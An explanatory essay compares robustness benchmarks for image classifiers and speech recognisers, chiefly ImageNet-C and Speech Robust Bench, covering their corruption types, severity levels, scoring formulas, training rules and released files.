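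Researchers still use the older suites. *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025), for example, used Aurora-2. But Aurora-2 has a vocabulary of only eleven words, so a result on it is little evidence of how well a system handles dictation or captions. Christensen and colleagues point out that a recogniser can largely solve the digit task by identifying vowels. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel, but most of the other digits are easy to tell apart without their consonants. Noise often hides quiet consonants such as "f" and "s" while the vowels remain audible, so the digit task is a poor test of speech recognition in noise.

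Researchers also disagreed about how much room for improvement was left on Aurora-2. *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) describes the results after multi-condition training as so good that large gains were unlikely. Yet about one digit in five was still wrong at 5 dB, so the benchmark still left room for improvement at that noise level. Its narrow vocabulary was a more serious problem.

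Aurora-4's newspaper sentences are less dated, but modern systems also transcribe them accurately when there is no noise. The joint model that Likhomanenko and colleagues trained on five datasets had a WER of 2.0% on a clean Wall Street Journal test set. Aurora-4's prescribed training set is also small by current standards, with about 12 hours of speech compared with LibriSpeech's 960. Developers can train on other data and still use the test recordings, but their results are then not directly comparable with those of earlier entrants.

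Each suite also covered only a few kinds of difficulty. Shah and colleagues list separate datasets for reverberation, overlapping speakers, environmental noise and accents. They say one of the Aurora evaluations has diverse perturbations, but consider its speech too simple for modern recognisers. Almost none of the older suites included special effects, computer-generated voices or adversarial attacks.

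Researchers therefore had to combine suites, and they chose different ones. The 2017 paper *On the Relevance of Auditory-Based Gabor Features for Deep Learning* used Aurora-4 for the effects of noise and microphones, CHiME-2 for a range of SNRs, and CHiME-3 for real recordings. Likhomanenko and colleagues cite early work on neural networks that used Aurora-2 in one case and Aurora-4 in another.

Speech researchers made their tests harder over two decades, so reported error rates rose from 12.2% on set A of Aurora-2 to 34.5% on Aurora-4 and 38.6% on CHiME-6, even though recognisers improved greatly.

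## How does ImageNet-C test image classifiers?

In 2017, image researchers had no agreed test of how well classifiers handle distorted pictures. That year, one team used random specks to fool Google's image-labelling service, another compared people with neural networks on noisy and blurred pictures, and a third used noisy and warped ones. When researchers choose their own distortions, the test can change from one paper to the next, and they can select the results that suit them. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to prevent both problems.

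In the ImageNet-C paper's results, SqueezeNet, a compact network, did worse than the older AlexNet on ten of the benchmark's 15 types of corruption, and it made 34% more errors on images with JPEG compression. But it made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, in fog, and after changes to brightness or contrast. Researchers could easily have cherry-picked those four results and presented SqueezeNet as the more robust network.

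### The same photographs in 75 versions

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. A classifier has to choose the right label for each one from 1,000 possibilities. It learns from about 1.2 million training images, and researchers usually measure its accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000. To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that alter these validation images in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. They also made one extra alteration per group for researchers to use during development.

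| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type for development |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself), impulse noise (as from bit errors) | Speckle noise |
| **Blur** | Defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| **Weather** | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| **Digital** | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression | Colour saturation |

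Each test corruption has five severity levels, from barely visible to very strong. Fifteen types at five levels make 75 versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The photographs and their labels stay the same, so if a classifier makes more errors on the foggy version than on the clean one, the fog caused the extra errors. Common Voice and other collections of real recordings can't isolate the effect of noise in this way, because their noisy and clean recordings also differ in speaker and wording.

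Real fog varies even when it is equally thick, so the program generates a different fog pattern for each photograph. Laboratories that ran the program themselves would therefore get slightly different test images. For this reason, the project's page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommends downloading the finished files. These are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

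Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, criticised ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotation, sideways shift or object blocking the view. To find out whether different kinds of noise are different tests, they trained three copies of a small network on a simplified version of ImageNet with five broad classes. One copy was trained with Gaussian noise, one with salt-and-pepper noise (a close relative of impulse noise) and one with speckle noise. Each copy kept at least 96% of its clean accuracy on the two kinds of noise it had not been trained with, while a network with ordinary training kept 79% to 87%. Training on one blur also helped with the other blurs.

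If that holds for the full ImageNet, a method that handles only noise and blur will improve seven of the 15 results. The final score weights all 15 corruption types equally, but there is no evidence that noise and blur make up nearly half of real image problems.

### What a classifier may learn from

Researchers may train a classifier on ImageNet and any other images, but they are not supposed to train it on the 15 test corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a draft of the paper, prohibited this for all 75 versions of the corruptions. The final paper only discourages it and says that anyone who does it should state so clearly. It allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring.

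The rule exists because Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well classifiers cope with corruptions that were not in their training data. People do this easily, for example when they see a photograph through a new Instagram filter. A good score on corruptions from the training data would not show this ability, just as a good score on the familiar noises in Aurora-2 would not.

The four development types, which include speckle noise and spatter, let a team compare settings for a new training method while keeping the 15 test types for the end. If the team instead picked the settings with the best ImageNet-C score, it would be fitting the method to the test, even though the network itself never trained on a test image.

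It is less certain how unfamiliar the test corruptions are. Laugros and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained on a permitted noise should also learn to handle much of the forbidden kind. But Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. They also briefly retrained ResNet-50, a standard network, with uniform noise, using a method called stability training, and it became no more robust even to ImageNet-C's noises. The results may differ because robustness transfers between corruptions more easily with five classes than with 1,000.

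Most benchmarks don't offer even an imperfect rule for how developers should use the measurements while building a system. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measure an extra property, such as robustness or fairness, alongside accuracy, and found no recommendation about this in 59 of them.

### From 75 error rates to one score

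A classifier f has an error rate on each version, written E for corruption c at severity s. A plain average of the 75 would be easy to calculate, but some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the reference, got 81.9% of the foggy images wrong on average and 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors. The corruption error (CE) is

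$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

It is usually written as a percentage. ResNet-50, for example, has a corruption error of 66 for fog, which means that it made 66% as many errors as AlexNet, or about 54% of the foggy images. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types:

$$\text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c^f$$

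AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The researchers note that any classifier could replace AlexNet as the reference, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE would be the plain average error.

A classifier can get a low mCE in two ways. It may lose little accuracy when the images deteriorate, or it may lose a lot but start from a very low clean error. The relative corruption error isolates the loss by subtracting the clean error first:

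$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

(The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but its results fit only this version.) The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruption types. A score of 100 means the classifier loses as much accuracy as AlexNet does.

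The two scores can move in opposite directions. This invented example has only two corruptions, and the error rates are already averages over the five levels.

| | Clean | Noise | Blur | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| **Old model** | 30% | 72% | 48% | 85 | 97.5 |
| **New model** | 20% | 64% | 42% | 75 | 110 |

The new model's corruption errors are 64/80 = 80% for noise and 42/60 = 70% for blur, which average 75%. Its error rate rises by 44 points with noise and 22 with blur, while the reference model's rises by 40 and 20, so both ratios are 110%. The old model's error rate rises by 42 and 18 points, so its ratios are 105% and 90%.

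The new model makes fewer errors in every column, so it is the better choice of the two. Its relative mCE is worse because its accuracy was higher on clean images and fell further on corrupted ones. A classifier that gets every image wrong has a relative mCE of zero. Relative mCE helps explain why a model does well on corrupted images, but it is a poor guide to which model to use.

### Better classifiers, but hardly more robust

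Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of well-known networks that had trained on clean images only. The table lists some of them.

| | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet** | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| **VGG-19** | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| **ResNet-18** | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| **ResNet-50** | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| **DenseNet-121** | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| **ResNeXt-50** | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
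| **ResNeXt-101** | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. Its mCE was 76.7, compared with AlexNet's 100, but its clean error was also lower, at 23.9% compared with 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error rate was 78.9%, about 35 points above its clean error, and ResNet-50's was about 61%, or 37 points above.

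The average also hides some real changes between AlexNet and ResNet-50. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, so it lost much less accuracy than AlexNet under these corruptions. It was 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic stretching, but these two scores exaggerate the difference between the networks, because AlexNet loses little accuracy under either corruption and the divisor is therefore small. With JPEG compression, AlexNet lost about 17 points and ResNet-50 about 23. This six-point difference produced a score of 132, whereas with Gaussian noise, where both networks lost more than 45 points, a two-point difference produced a score of 104.

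ResNeXt-50 is a modified ResNet with parallel paths inside each block. Its clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 8.5 points lower. Its relative mCE was also lower, at 88.6 compared with 105 for ResNet-50, so better general accuracy was not the main reason for the improvement. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE. The researchers suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure of future progress than clean accuracy.

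They also tried several remedies on ResNet-50. One was based on histogram equalisation, which had been used in speech recognition to even out the statistics of noisy speech. A version for images, which evens out local contrast, lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. A program that removes noise from images raised it to 82.1. The researchers thought the program had removed fine detail from images that were not noisy, so the damage on other corruptions outweighed the benefit on noise. It would probably have looked successful in a test with only noisy images.

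### ImageNet-P and stability

The same paper introduced a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer while an image changes slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways by one pixel at a time or grows gradually brighter. There are ten such perturbations. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels:

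$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left(f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right)$$

For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the metric compares each frame's prediction with the prediction for the clean first frame. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that labelled every frame of a frog video "teapot" would get a perfect score of zero. ResNet-18 changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when an object gradually changed size. The mean flip rate is a classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations. VGG-19 had a better mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE, so stability and accuracy on corrupted images are separate properties.

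### What vision researchers did with it

With ImageNet-C as a common test, researchers could compare new training methods directly. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that makes several altered copies of each training image. It applies one to three random operations, such as a rotation, to each copy, then blends the copies with one another and with the original. The training loss also increases if the network gives different predictions for the original and two such blends.

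Many of the standard operations resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, so the researchers excluded noise, blur, and changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness. They also removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment, a rival method, before testing it. All the methods in the comparison used ResNet-50.

| | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
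| **Standard training** | 23.9% | 80.6 | 79 | 84 | 77 |
| **AutoAugment, without overlaps** | 22.8% | 72.7 | 69 | 80 | 57 |
| **AugMix** | 22.4% | 68.4 | 65 | 66 | 69 |

AugMix had lower error than standard training on all 15 corruptions and on clean images. Its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P was 37.4, compared with 57.2 for standard training. The separate columns also show differences that the mCE averages out. AugMix was much better than AutoAugment on motion blur but clearly worse on pixelation, which would matter to someone who has to enlarge small images. These results are good evidence that AugMix helps with unfamiliar corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, though such gains often don't carry over to natural distribution shift.

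Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project page includes a public leaderboard for ImageNet-C. Every entry is a ResNet-50 trained on the standard ImageNet images, so a team can't improve its rank by using a larger network. The baseline has an mCE of 76.7, AugMix has 65.3, and AugMix combined with DeepAugment has 53.6.

These figures differ from those in the AugMix paper, where standard training scored 80.6 and AugMix 68.4. The leaderboard includes a warning about the different baselines. Both baselines are ResNet-50 networks with a clean error of about 23.9%, yet their scores are almost four points apart. Group-wise Inhibition, another method on the leaderboard, improves on the official baseline by only 1.4 points. A gain of that size means little unless the team also trained its own baseline in the same way. AugMix improved on its own baseline by 12.2 points in the paper, close to the 11.4 on the leaderboard,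 so the improvement is more reliable than either score.

ImageNet-C scores also depend on how researchers process the images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers had used slightly different procedures. Processing also affected results on RobustBench, a set of leaderboards for robust image classifiers. Its maintainers run the standard evaluation of each model themselves, independently of its developers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). For corruptions, they report average accuracy without dividing by AlexNet's errors. Until May 2022, their program enlarged and cropped the ImageNet-C images, which were already the right size. When the maintainers corrected this, the top two entries changed places, as Croce and colleagues report on the project's page. At the same time, they added a second set of corruptions, based on the three-dimensional shape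 of the scene, partly to check whether some models had become too closely fitted to ImageNet-C.

The shared files also make it easy to examine one corruption at a time. In an example on the same page, a network with standard training got 74.4% of 1,000 small images right in the heaviest fog, while three networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across this suite, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this serious weakness.

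ImageNet-C remains in use, although *LAION-C* (2025) argues that it may no longer be hard enough for modern models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large vision model, includes ImageNet-C in its main comparison. DINOv3 and two rivals, PEcore and SigLIP 2, had accuracies of 88.4% to 89.3% on the ordinary validation set. As with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, the models differed more on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, DINOv3 scored 19.6, PEcore 22.7 and SigLIP 2 30.0.

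Other researchers have applied the design to different tasks. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* describes a version for object detection, in which a system finds and names the objects in a picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested models that answer questions about images, using 49 types of alteration in 133 settings. As a reference, they used the accuracy each model lost when the image was removed, because AlexNet can't answer questions. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 90.2% of the questions in one test correctly with the images and 42.0% without them. A corruption that lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points would therefore remove about a tenth of the benefit of seeing the image.

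Saxena and colleagues also found that severity levels are unreliable for comparing different corruptions. On the same test, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. The designers set each corruption's scale separately, so level 1 of one corruption can be harder than the top level of another.

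## How is the same design built for speech?

Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, follows ImageNet-C's basic design. Its first version had 69 perturbations. The number had risen to 114 by September 2024 and was the same in the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2025.

The total counts every severity level separately, as ImageNet-C's total of 75 does. It covers 25 alterations and two adversarial attacks, each at four levels, and six sets of speech that have no levels. The six sets are accented speech, synthetic speech, close and distant recordings of meetings, and close and distant recordings of dinner parties.

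### Simulate, transcribe, score

A program first creates the perturbed recordings, and the recogniser transcribes them along with the clean originals and the real recordings. A scoring program then compares the transcripts with the references and calculates the word error rate (WER) in each condition. The WER degradation (WERD) is that rate minus the rate on clean speech. The averages also adjust for how badly each condition damages the sound.

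Shah and colleagues sort the test material into six groups:

| Group | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean speech** | Audiobooks and TED talks | Real recordings |
| **Social gatherings** | Meetings and dinner parties | Real recordings |
| **Speech variations** | Accents and synthetic voices | Real recordings for accents, speech generators for the rest |
| **Environmental effects** | Background noise, echo and rooms | Programs alter the clean speech |
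| **Digital augmentations** | White noise, filters, volume and special effects | Programs alter the clean speech |
| **Adversarial attacks** | Small changes aimed at one recogniser | Programs alter the clean speech |

The clean speech comes from three public test sets. LibriSpeech provides 2,620 recordings of English audiobooks by 40 readers, TED-LIUM provides 1,155 recordings from TED talks by 16 speakers, and Multilingual LibriSpeech provides 2,385 recordings of Spanish audiobooks by 20 readers. The researchers included the talks because audiobooks may lack variety in words and pronunciation.

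That makes 6,160 recordings, compared with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet-C, for each of which a classifier gives one answer. But a speech recogniser can make a mistake on any word, and the LibriSpeech recordings alone contain more than 50,000 words. Those recordings last 5.4 hours, so a developer who runs the 25 alterations at all four levels has to transcribe roughly 540 hours of audio.

Before scoring, the program removes punctuation and capitals. The researchers do not mention converting numbers to a common form, so a recogniser that writes numbers as digits probably loses points. Most of these errors occur on the clean recording too, so the subtraction in WERD removes them. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because they choose from a fixed list of labels.

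### Noise and rooms

For background noise, Shah and colleagues use four public collections and make a separate version of the test recordings with each:

- ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips of everyday sounds such as rain and barking dogs.
- MUSAN is a collection of 2,016 music, speech and noise files.
- WHAM! provides nine hours of background sound from places such as cafés and bars.
- Microsoft's MS-SNSD provides 51 noise recordings.

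Music and other people's voices, both from MUSAN, are two further perturbations. Another is white noise, a steady hiss made of random numbers.

The main text of the published paper lists signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB for environmental noise, but the table in the appendix lists 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. The table is almost certainly right. The September 2024 version by Shah and colleagues has the same table and doesn't mention the other range for noise. The limits for the adversarial attacks run from 10 to 40 dB, so the main text probably gives the attack figures by mistake.

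When the added sound is another voice, it can make the task unclear. At 0 dB the two voices are equally strong, but the reference transcript contains only one of them. A recogniser that transcribed both perfectly would still have many insertion errors, and the recording doesn't indicate which speaker it should ignore. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't introduce a second correct label.

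The benchmark adds reverberation using impulse responses from simulated and real rooms. The simulated rooms have known dimensions and materials, so the researchers grade their impulse responses by RT60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. They grade the real ones by the speech-to-reverberation modulation energy ratio (SRMR). Speech grows louder and softer a few times a second, and reverberation smooths this rhythm and adds faster fluctuations. SRMR compares the energy of the slow fluctuations with that of the fast ones, so a lower value means more reverberation. For each test recording, the program picks a random room from the required severity level and convolves the speech with its impulse response.

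The echo perturbation is much simpler than reverberation in a real room. It adds a single delayed copy of the speech at about a third of the original amplitude. In the convolution formula, this is an impulse response with only two nonzero values. Only the delay changes across the four levels, from an eighth of a second to a full second.

These are the settings for some of the perturbations:

| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
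|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise, music or voices (SNR)** | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| **Simulated rooms (average RT60)** | 0.27 s | 0.58 s | 0.99 s | 1.33 s |
| **Real rooms (average SRMR)** | 9.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| **Echo (how late the copy arrives)** | 0.125 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| **Resampling (share of samples kept)** | 75% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| **Low-pass filter (upper limit)** | 4,000 Hz | 2,833 Hz | 1,666 Hz | 500 Hz |
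| **High-pass filter (lower limit)** | 500 Hz | 1,333 Hz | 2,166 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
| **Volume** | × 10 | × 20 | × 30 | × 40 |
| **Faster speed or tempo** | × 1.25 | × 1.5 | × 1.75 | × 2 |
| **Slower speed or tempo** | × 0.875 | × 0.75 | × 0.625 | × 0.5 |
| **Higher or lower pitch (octaves)** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

(The paper prints most of the filter limits in kilohertz, but this must be a slip, since recordings with 16,000 samples per second contain nothing above 8 kHz.)

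### Filters, volume and speed

Resampling reduces the number of measurements per second. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Level 2 reduces a recording from 16,000 samples per second to 8,000, so the recording loses everything above 4,000 Hz, as on a traditional telephone line. At level 4 it loses everything above 1,000 Hz. The low-pass filter also removes high frequencies, and the high-pass filter removes low ones.

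The volume perturbation only makes recordings louder. The program multiplies every sample by 10 or more and sets any result above the largest permitted value to that value. This clipping flattens the peaks of the waveform, which listeners hear as harsh distortion. Level 1 clips every sample above a tenth of the maximum, and level 4 clips every sample above a fortieth. There is no test for recordings that are too quiet, although people often speak too far from a microphone.

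Playing a recording at double speed halves its length and raises every frequency by an octave. Changing the tempo alters only the length, and changing the pitch alters only the frequencies. At level 4, the speed perturbation therefore combines the tempo and pitch changes. If a recogniser works at double tempo but fails at double speed, the higher pitch is the likely cause. The separation isn't perfect, because programs that change tempo or pitch alone add some artefacts of their own.

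Raising the tempo of a recording also doesn't quite reproduce fast speech. People who talk quickly drop and merge sounds, so "did you eat" may become "jeet". The program shortens everything equally and keeps every consonant.

Shah and colleagues classify these changes of speed, tempo and pitch as special effects, together with five others. One boosts the bass and another the treble, each by up to 50 dB, which multiplies the power by 100,000. Chorus adds wavering copies of the voice, and a phaser gives the voice a sweeping, hollow sound. Tremolo makes the volume dip 20 times a second, and at level 4 it dips to silence.

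The benchmark includes special effects because digital media often contain them and people usually understand the words anyway. This makes sense for a company that subtitles films or games, but a doctor who dictates notes will hardly ever need a recogniser that can handle a phaser. Special effects make up 11 of the 25 graded alterations, and the benchmark, like ImageNet-C, does not weight its perturbations by how often they occur.

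### Accents, meetings and synthetic voices

Programs can't imitate accents or conversations convincingly, so Shah and colleagues had to find real recordings in which the accent or the conversation is the main difficulty.

For English accents, they began with the test set of Common Voice, whose contributors can state their accent. They kept the 640 clips in which the speaker had stated a non-American accent and the sound was clean. A clip counted as clean if it scored at least 3.4 on DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality from 1 to 5.

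The filter seems to have worked fairly well. The researchers also convert DNSMOS scores to a scale where the average is 50 and higher numbers mean worse sound. On this scale, the clean speech scores 23, the accented English clips score 33, and clean speech with WHAM! noise at 10 dB scores 72. So if a recogniser does much worse on the accented clips, background noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

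Part of any WERD on accented speech could still come from differences other than accent, because the researchers compare these clips with clean speech from LibriSpeech, which has different sentences, speakers and microphones. American clips from Common Voice that passed the same filter would have made a better comparison, but the researchers left American speakers out.

The set is also small. About a quarter of the clips, around 160, have South Asian accents, and another quarter have British ones. The remaining 320 or so cover all other accents. The benchmark can therefore give a useful average for non-American English, but little evidence about, for example, Nigerian or Scottish speakers.

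The meetings come from the AMI corpus and the dinner parties from CHiME-6. In both, each speaker wore a microphone while other microphones in the room recorded the same conversation. The Wall Street Journal recordings were made the same way. The words and voices are identical, so any difference in WER between the close and distant recordings comes from the microphone and its position. The researchers removed clips with fewer than three words, since these are often just fillers.

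Comparing the dinner parties with audiobooks is much less informative, because the guests speak spontaneously, interrupt each other and cook. Shah and colleagues say they made sure that their real recordings have no other corruption that could confuse the results, but their quality scores suggest otherwise. The close recordings of the dinner parties score 80, worse than clean speech with WHAM! noise at 10 dB. The distant ones score 102, the same as clean speech with that noise at 0 dB. The benchmark can't separate errors caused by the noise from errors caused by the conversation.

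Another perturbation uses synthetic voices. YourTTS, a speech generator, converts each English transcript to speech in the voice of a randomly chosen speaker from a corpus with 12 accents. Another generator, Bark, produces the Spanish speech. The words stay the same, but the speaker, the accent and the rhythm change. If a recogniser makes more errors, the cause may be the artificial voice or the accent. Poor sound quality is an unlikely cause for English, because the YourTTS speech scores slightly better on DNSMOS than the clean recordings.

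### Attacks

One adversarial attack computes a new harmful sound for each test recording. The other computes a single sound from a separate set of recordings and adds it to every test recording. Shah and colleagues consider the single sound more realistic, since an attacker could insert it in a transcription service without knowing what people will say.

The attacks use the internal calculations of the recogniser under test, so testers need access to the full model. They can't run the attacks on a commercial service that only accepts audio and returns text. Each recogniser also faces different sounds, because the attacks tailor the sounds to that recogniser.

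### Choice by choice

The table compares the two benchmarks.

| | ImageNet-C | Speech Robust Bench | What happened to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base data** | 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set | 6,160 clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks | Carried over |
| **Perturbation types** | 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 25 graded alterations, plus synthetic voices | Changed, because sound has different faults |
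| **Severity levels** | Five | Four | Carried over with one level fewer |
| **Real data** | None beyond the original photographs | Accents, meetings and dinner parties | Changed, because programs can't imitate these |
| **Adversarial tests** | None | Two types | Exclusion dropped |
| **Held-out perturbations** | Four extra types for development | None | Dropped |
| **Training rule** | Discourages training on the test corruptions and requires disclosure | None | Dropped |
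| **Release of files** | All 75 versions, with code | Code and most of the audio | Mostly carried over |

Some speech perturbations closely resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. Resampling lowers the resolution of a recording, as pixelation does for an image. Ordinary blur and reverberation are both convolutions, in two dimensions for an image and one for a recording. Reverberation spreads each sound only forwards in time, whereas blur spreads each point of an image in all directions.

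JPEG compression in ImageNet-C, however, has no counterpart here. None of the 25 alterations imitates an MP3 file, the compression in a mobile phone call or the gaps in an internet call with a bad connection. These problems are common and easy to produce with software. They are the clearest omission from the suite, which does include phaser and tremolo effects.

In one respect, speech researchers can make more realistic perturbations than image researchers. Sound waves add together, so a program can mix real recordings of a café and a speaker, and the result is close to what a microphone in the café would have picked up, except that the speaker doesn't raise their voice over the noise. Fog, however, hides distant objects more than near ones, and adding a picture of fog to a photograph doesn't reproduce this effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated their fog with an algorithm that draws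 random cloud-like patterns.

Both benchmarks apply one perturbation at a time, which makes the cause of an error easier to find. But the artificial recordings never combine noise and echo, and neither did the earlier speech tests that Ribas and colleagues criticised. A recogniser that handles each one separately may still fail when they occur together, as in a noisy kitchen.

The lack of a rule against training on the test perturbations is a more serious difference, because a recogniser trained on them would look more robust than it is. Speech Robust Bench takes its room impulse responses from a 2017 study by Ko and colleagues on training recognisers with artificial reverberation, so a developer may well have trained on the same rooms.

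A recogniser may also have trained on some of the noise. Shah and colleagues say they took it from the test portions of the four collections, but their list of datasets names a test portion only for WHAM! and MS-SNSD. For MUSAN and ESC-50, it gives the size of the entire collection. Developers often add MUSAN noise to their training data, and the benchmark score would not show whether a recogniser had trained on the same clips.

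A ban on noisy training data wouldn't work, because the larger training sets are bound to contain street noise and echo. The recognisers that Shah and colleagues tested had trained on 960 to 680,000 hours of speech. But developers could state which noise collections and impulse responses they deliberately added, as ImageNet-C requires for its corruptions. Testers could then judge a recogniser trained with MUSAN by its results on the other three collections, much as Aurora-2 separated familiar noises from unfamiliar ones.

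Speech Robust Bench also has no equivalent of ImageNet-C's four development corruptions. A developer could use the published code to make one from another noise collection, but two teams would probably choose different collections.

An early draft, but not the published version, also had a counterpart to ImageNet-P, which measures whether a classifier's answers stay stable. Shah and colleagues added 30 samples of white noise and 30 background recordings to each utterance, always at 10 dB, and measured how much the WER varied.

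### The released files

Shah and colleagues encourage developers to use the finished audio instead of making their own, as the ImageNet-C project does with its images. The *speech_robust_bench_public* dataset on Hugging Face contains about 280,000 English audiobook recordings, or 107 for each original. It also has 234,000 in Spanish, 243,000 in French and 339,000 in German, along with the meeting and dinner party recordings and the 640 clean accented clips.

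Many of the perturbations involve randomness. Hugging Face's *speech-aug*, a fixed noisy copy of test sets in 51 languages, comes with a warning that if a program picks new noise in every run, a difference of one or two points in WER may be due to chance.

The release omits the adversarial recordings because each recogniser needs its own. It also omits the perturbed TED talks because the TED-LIUM licence forbids distributing altered copies, although the September 2024 version of the paper listed them as part of the release. Developers therefore have to make both sets themselves, and small differences between laboratories' results are less reliable on the TED talks than on the audiobooks.

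## How hard should a perturbation be, and could a listener still follow?

Shah and colleagues filter recordings or add noise to them, and keep the transcript of the clean version as the correct answer. Every perturbation suite does something similar, which assumes that the alteration does not change the right answer and that the altered input still contains enough information to find it. If the second assumption fails, a recogniser is penalised for missing words that nobody could have made out.

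These assumptions are fairly safe for ImageNet-C because a classifier only has to choose a category. Heavy fog may hide the wheels and windows of a school bus, but a large yellow outline can be enough to label it correctly.

A speech recogniser has to recover every word, and LibriSpeech's test recordings have about 20 words each. If a listener had a 95% chance of catching each word, independently of the others, the chance of catching all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. WER is less strict because it counts errors word by word, but the best possible WER is still above zero if some words can no longer be heard. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, raises the same problem for real recordings. Indistinct speech and mistakes in the transcripts leave every dataset with some irreducible error, and machine error rates alone don't show how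 large it is.

Whether people can recover a word also depends on the words around it, so a noisy word may be unrecognizable on its own but easy to recognize in a sentence. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, describes a 1963 experiment in which groups of 22 to 29 people listened to excerpts from quiet conversations. They got about 45% of the words wrong when an excerpt lasted 0.3 seconds, 15% at one second and 5% at two seconds.

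Shah and colleagues believe that people can usually follow digitally altered speech. They don't report a listening test to support this, but other researchers have measured how well people understand speech under similar conditions.

### The hardest levels of Speech Robust Bench

These are rough verdicts on six of the benchmark's hardest settings:

| Hardest level | What remains | Could a listener follow? |
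|---|---|---|
| **Noise at 0 dB** | Speech and noise of equal power | Yes, with some errors in everyday noise |
| **Double tempo** | Normal pitch, half the length | Yes, with few errors |
| **Double speed** | Half the length, an octave higher | Probably |
| **Resampling to an eighth** | Frequencies below 1,000 Hz | Probably much of a sentence, but not every word |
| **High-pass filter at 3,000 Hz** | Frequencies above 3,000 Hz | Probably only in part |
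| **Low-pass filter at 500 Hz** | Frequencies below 500 Hz | Probably not |

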